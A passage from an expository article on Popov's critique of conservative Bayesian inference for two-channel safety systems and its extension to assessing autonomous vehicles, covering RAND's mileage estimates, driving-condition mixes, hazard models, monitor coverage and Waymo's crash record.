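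The model gives no answer if each channel fails once, on different demands. A perfect B could not have failed, and an imperfect B could not have worked when A failed, so the prior gives the record zero probability. Popov suggests processing such records in batches, one failure at a time, but doubts that this is useful. It does not solve the problem, because after the first failure the model gives the second zero probability.

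### Popov's example

Popov illustrates these results with 5,000 demands and a 50% prior belief that B is perfect. In this model, the system is perfect only if B is. The prior for A's pfd has an average of about 1 in 1,100 and an upper limit of 1 in 100. Popov presents the results as graphs, and the percentages below come from the same formulas.

| Record over 5,000 demands | Belief in perfection, white-box | Belief in perfection, black-box |
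|---|---|---|
| No failures | 50% or more | about 86% |
| A fails once, alone | 100% | about 86% |
| B fails once, alone | 0% | about 86% |
| Both fail once, together | 0% | 0% |

The black-box model counts a failure of one channel as a system success, so it ignores evidence in the test log that refutes the claim of perfection. If B alone fails once, the white-box model gives an expected system pfd of about 1 in 5,900, while the black-box model gives about 1 in 41,000. An assessor relying on the black-box figure would overstate the system's reliability about sevenfold.

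A clean record raises belief in B's perfection if an imperfect B would fail more often than A. Popov states that this belief always rises, even in the most conservative version of the prior, in which an imperfect B has exactly A's pfd. In that version, however, it does not change, because an imperfect B fails on exactly the demands on which A fails, and the chance of a clean demand is 1 − *a* whether or not B is perfect. In the appendices, the proof shows only that belief does not fall, and the formula for this case makes the prior and posterior beliefs equal.

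It is reasonable for the belief to stay at 50%, because if A handled all 5,000 demands, the system never needed B, and the record cannot show whether B would have covered for A. The record is still good evidence about A, so the expected system pfd improves from about 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 11,900. The black-box model again gives about 1 in 41,000, because it cannot separate A's contribution from B's. A prior designed to be conservative can therefore give a more optimistic answer when the assessor leaves out the channel records. Popov found the same ordering numerically but warns that it may depend on the distributions chosen for the example.

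Two of the graphs also have problems in the special case where an imperfect B has exactly A's pfd. B can never fail alone in this case, so Bayes' rule gives no answer for a record in which it does, yet Popov plots one. The graph for a joint failure shows different results for the two models, although their formulas are identical in this case. Neither problem affects the result for a failure of A alone, which is the main evidence against the prior.

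Popov concludes that the prior is brittle and doubts that it suits practical assessment. Popov advises against black-box inference whenever the prior relies on one channel's perfection, because such inference leaves out evidence that could overturn the prior. This advice applies to the conservative Bayesian papers on two-channel systems, which use only the system's record. Popov does not reject combining perfection with conservatism and thinks some other form of prior could avoid these problems, but leaves finding one to future work. The analysis covers only 1-out-of-2 systems, while some protection systems need two working channels out of three or four.

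## Applying the method to autonomous vehicles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as a demand and each death as a failure. The death rate for American drivers in 2013 was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least this safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

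In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied CBI to the same question. They supposed the developers were aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, an assessor who is 90% sure the developers have succeeded needs only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

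The case for a strong prior depends on safety monitors, comparatively simple subsystems that watch the main driving software and can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify a simple monitor by conventional methods, but they have no comparable way to verify software that learned to recognise objects from examples.

The strong prior loses its advantage with one death in the record. Zhao and colleagues set a lower limit of one death in a million billion miles, and under that limit the assessor who was 90% sure then needs about 1.56 billion miles.

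Popov's 2021 objections to CBI concerned systems with two channels. Popov (2026) extended them to calculations based on road miles in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a keynote talk on 7 April. Popov objects that most of these calculations assume a record without accidents, although the American road safety regulator had recorded 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems in about a year. Popov's more fundamental objection is that RAND's method and CBI both use the same accident probability for every mile, whether driven in sunshine or heavy rain, and he calls ignoring the conditions of use "simply a poor practice".

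### Separating the driving conditions

No one can justify a claim that a car is safe everywhere, so developers define an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to drive, such as road type, weather and traffic. Accident risk can still vary widely within the ODD. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that the usual defence, that the recorded miles are typical and future miles will resemble them, relies on a similarity that is hard to justify and even harder to enforce.

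Suppose a type of car has one accident per 10 million miles on dry motorways and one per million on wet city streets. If the fleet drives 90% of its miles on dry motorways and the rest on wet city streets, it averages 1.9 accidents per 10 million miles. A car with the same hardware and software but the opposite mix of roads averages 9.1. If the safety target were 3 per 10 million, the fleet would meet it, but this car's accident rate would be about three times the target.

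Popov's multivariate inference therefore learns about the mix and the risks separately. The accident probability for a randomly chosen mile is

Σ (share of miles in condition *i*) × (accident probability per mile in condition *i*).

The assessor needs a prior for the risk in each condition and another for the mix of conditions. For the mix, Popov uses a Dirichlet distribution, which again works like a count of imaginary miles to which the assessor adds the real ones.

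The keynote has an example with five conditions and five cars, which together drive 500 miles without an accident. Popov sets the risks far higher than those of real cars to make the effects visible. The figures below follow from his priors and mileages.

| Condition | Expected share of miles, before | Expected share, after | Accident risk per mile, before | Accident risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
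| 1 | 10% | 23% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 214 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 1 in 401 | 1 in 463 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1 in 751 | 1 in 806 |
| 4 | 30% | 18% | 1 in 501 | 1 in 539 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 1 in 401 | 1 in 466 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 in 436 | 1 in 408 |

The 500 miles without an accident lower the estimated risk in every condition, but the overall risk rises because the cars spent more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, and less in condition 3, the safest. A black-box model would use only the accident-free mileage, so its estimate of the risk would fall.

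In this example, CBI gives a slightly more optimistic answer than the multivariate model. If the 500 miles include two accidents, Popov considers CBI too pessimistic to be of much use. He concludes that CBI uses the most conservative prior within the wrong model.

CBI's guarantee still holds, because it gives the worst case only for an accident probability that stays constant. Popov's alternative removes that assumption but needs a complete prior for every condition, which CBI was meant to avoid. The prior matters most for rare conditions, where the fleet has driven least. Popov also treats the risks in different conditions as independent, so a good record in sunshine doesn't change the estimated risk in rain.

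### The fleet and the single car

A fleet's average accident risk may be enough for a manufacturer, but a passenger is exposed to the risk of one car. No single car will drive enough miles for its accident risk to be measured from its own record. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes estimating each car's mix of driving conditions from its own miles and the risk in each condition from the whole fleet's record.

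In the keynote's example, this gives the first car an accident risk of about 1 in 529 miles and the third car about 1 in 388. Both estimates use the same fleet accident data, but they differ because the third car drove 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition, while the first car drove only 7.

A manufacturer could use such estimates to warn or stop only the cars operating in conditions where the safety claim does not hold. Popov contrasts this with Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which recalled its whole fleet after an accident in Phoenix. A manufacturer could also use the calculation to judge whether a car is likely to be safe enough in a new city, provided it can predict the mix of conditions there and the fleet has already encountered those conditions.

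### Predicting accidents from hazards and failures

Popov has also predicted accidents from how a car's subsystems fail. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), written with Strigini and researchers at Intel, models a car on a motorway. The car drives normally until a hazard appears, such as a vehicle that comes too close. The perception system, which identifies objects around the car, either detects the hazard at once or misses it for a moment. The hazard then passes or ends in an accident. The model also includes false alarms, which can surprise other drivers.

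The researchers measured the timing of hazards in highD, a set of drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. They counted a hazard whenever two vehicles could have collided within five seconds if the one in front braked and the one behind accelerated. A hazard lasted about 4 seconds on average, and the next began about 18 seconds later. They used a second public dataset, released by Lyft, to estimate how often a standard object detector misses an object, and for how long.

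They then varied the chance that perception overlooks a hazard, to see how strongly it affects safety. Two other inputs are also important: the chance that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, and the chance that the safety monitor fails to prevent an accident when perception has worked. They had no suitable data for either, so they assumed a range of values for each. The results cover 9,100 hours, which is just over a year of nonstop driving and about a million kilometres.

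| Assumed failures | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | almost 2% |
| Perception overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000 | about 8% |
| Monitor fails on 1 correctly perceived hazard in a million | above 80% |

For comparison, the paper's target for matching human drivers is one severe accident in 100,000 hours, which gives about a 9% chance of one over the same period. The two perception results meet that target, but Popov and colleagues say that even the 2% compares unfavourably with human drivers, who cover hundreds of millions of kilometres between deaths. Whether the results match human drivers therefore depends on how severe an "accident" in the model is meant to be.

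The monitor has such a large effect because the car meets well over a million hazards in 9,100 hours, and in the model a monitor failure leads straight to an accident. By contrast, the model assumes that only about 1 in 10,000 overlooked hazards leads to an accident, so if perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, it causes an accident on about 1 hazard in 100 million, a hundredth of the monitor's contribution. But the paper also cites a miss rate of about 1% for a good detector, and at that rate perception would contribute about as much as the monitor. The finding that monitors matter most therefore depends partly on optimistic input values for perception.

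False alarms made little difference, and neither did how long the car overlooked a hazard. Engineers therefore need only rough estimates of both, as long as the true values lie within the range the researchers tried.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) extend the model to eight driving states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking or not. Braking stands for a hazard. An accident counts as serious if the car is moving faster than 15 metres per second and minor otherwise. They used a proprietary dataset of human driving to estimate how cars move between these states. Of the 56 possible transitions, seven never occurred in the data and four others occurred at most four times.

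The failure rates are again assumed values. If perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 in every braking state, the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours is about 0.1%, and the chance of a minor one is about 0.12%. Failures of the driving policy, which covers planning and the safety monitors, have a larger effect. The chance of an accident of either kind is just over 3% at the higher of two assumed policy failure rates, and well below 1% at a rate ten times lower. The policy failure rates are measured over time, so they cannot be compared with the 2022 figures, which are chances per hazard.

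At high speed, the same perception miss rate does more harm between intersections than at them, but at low speed it does more harm at intersections. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers first improve perception for high-speed driving between intersections.

The model is mainly useful before a fleet has driven enough to establish its accident rate directly, when designers must decide how reliable each subsystem has to be. The researchers accept that after that point, running the driving data through the model would give a less certain answer than the direct estimate, and they do not offer the model as a substitute for a long driving record.

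### A monitor has no success rate of its own

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses a main component with a checker that looks for errors in its output. The checker's *coverage* is the chance that it flags a failure of the main component, given that one has occurred. Coverage depends on which failures the main component produces, so engineers cannot assume that a checker will have the same coverage in another system. For the same reason, if a safety monitor catches, say, 99% of errors when tested separately, entering that figure in such a model can be a mistake.

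As with two redundant channels, simply multiplying the two components' average failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if both vary between demands. The correct chance of an undetected failure is

(chance that the main component fails) × (1 − average coverage) − covariance,

where the average runs over all demands and the covariance measures whether the checker does better or worse on the demands that are hard for the main component.

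Suppose perception misses 1 hazard in 1,000 in clear weather and 50 in 1,000 in fog, and that 10% of hazards occur in fog. The monitor catches 99% of the misses in clear weather but only 50% in fog. Its average coverage across all hazards is about 94%. But most misses happen in fog, so the monitor catches only about 57% of them. An assessor who used the average would underestimate the undetected misses about sevenfold.

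Retraining the perception system can change the monitor's coverage even if the monitor itself is unchanged. A new version might make fewer errors overall but more of the kind that the monitor misses, which would make the car less safe. This weakens the argument for a strong prior based on a well-verified monitor. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat a constant failure rate during software updates only as a first approximation.

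### Testing on difficult scenarios

Because road testing takes so many miles, regulators and developers have turned to scenario-based testing, in which a car must handle a set of difficult situations on the road, on a proving ground or in a simulator. In the keynote, Popov says it is unclear what safety claim a pass would support, or with how much confidence. The set may leave out an important scenario, and a simulator may miss an accident that would happen on the road. Popov also co-wrote *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025).

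Popov favours a mixture of road driving, proving grounds and simulation, but knew of no work on how to combine them to reduce the risk from overlooked scenarios. In the keynote, he presents this as early work and invites collaborators.

### Evidence from Waymo's fleet

RAND's figure of 275 million miles looks more achievable than it did in 2016. The keynote cites Waymo's comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, about a fifth of RAND's figure. Popov notes that Waymo claims its cars are safer than human drivers.

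A record of 56.7 million miles is most useful as evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count. Popov and colleagues give the average distance human drivers travel as several million kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths. At that injury rate, human drivers would have about 20 injuries over the same distance. If a fleet had only four, chance could hardly explain the difference. Comparing the fleet with the wrong human drivers could still distort the result, and more miles would not correct that error.

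The evidence about deaths is much thinner. At the American death rate RAND used, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a slightly better than even chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a death. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death. An assessor could argue that whatever prevents injury crashes also prevents deaths, but that is a further assumption, which the injury count does not test.

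RAND's figure of 275 million miles also applies only if no deaths occur. With one death, the same classical method would require about 435 million. An assessor can still estimate an accident rate from a record that includes crashes, but the claim must then be that accidents are rare enough.

Developers also update the software while the miles accumulate. Zhao and colleagues consider an old version that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The new version can need more miles because the assessor strongly believed that the old version was very safe, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

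Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a car that moves to a new city. The roads a fleet uses can also change abruptly, for example if a regulator barred a company's driverless cars from freeways. An accident rate averaged over freeways and city streets would not directly describe cars restricted to city streets. Popov's inference could adjust the average, but it requires separate counts of miles and accidents for each condition. Popov looked for such data in American, British and German accident databases and found none detailed enough, so the published examples of the method all use invented numbers.
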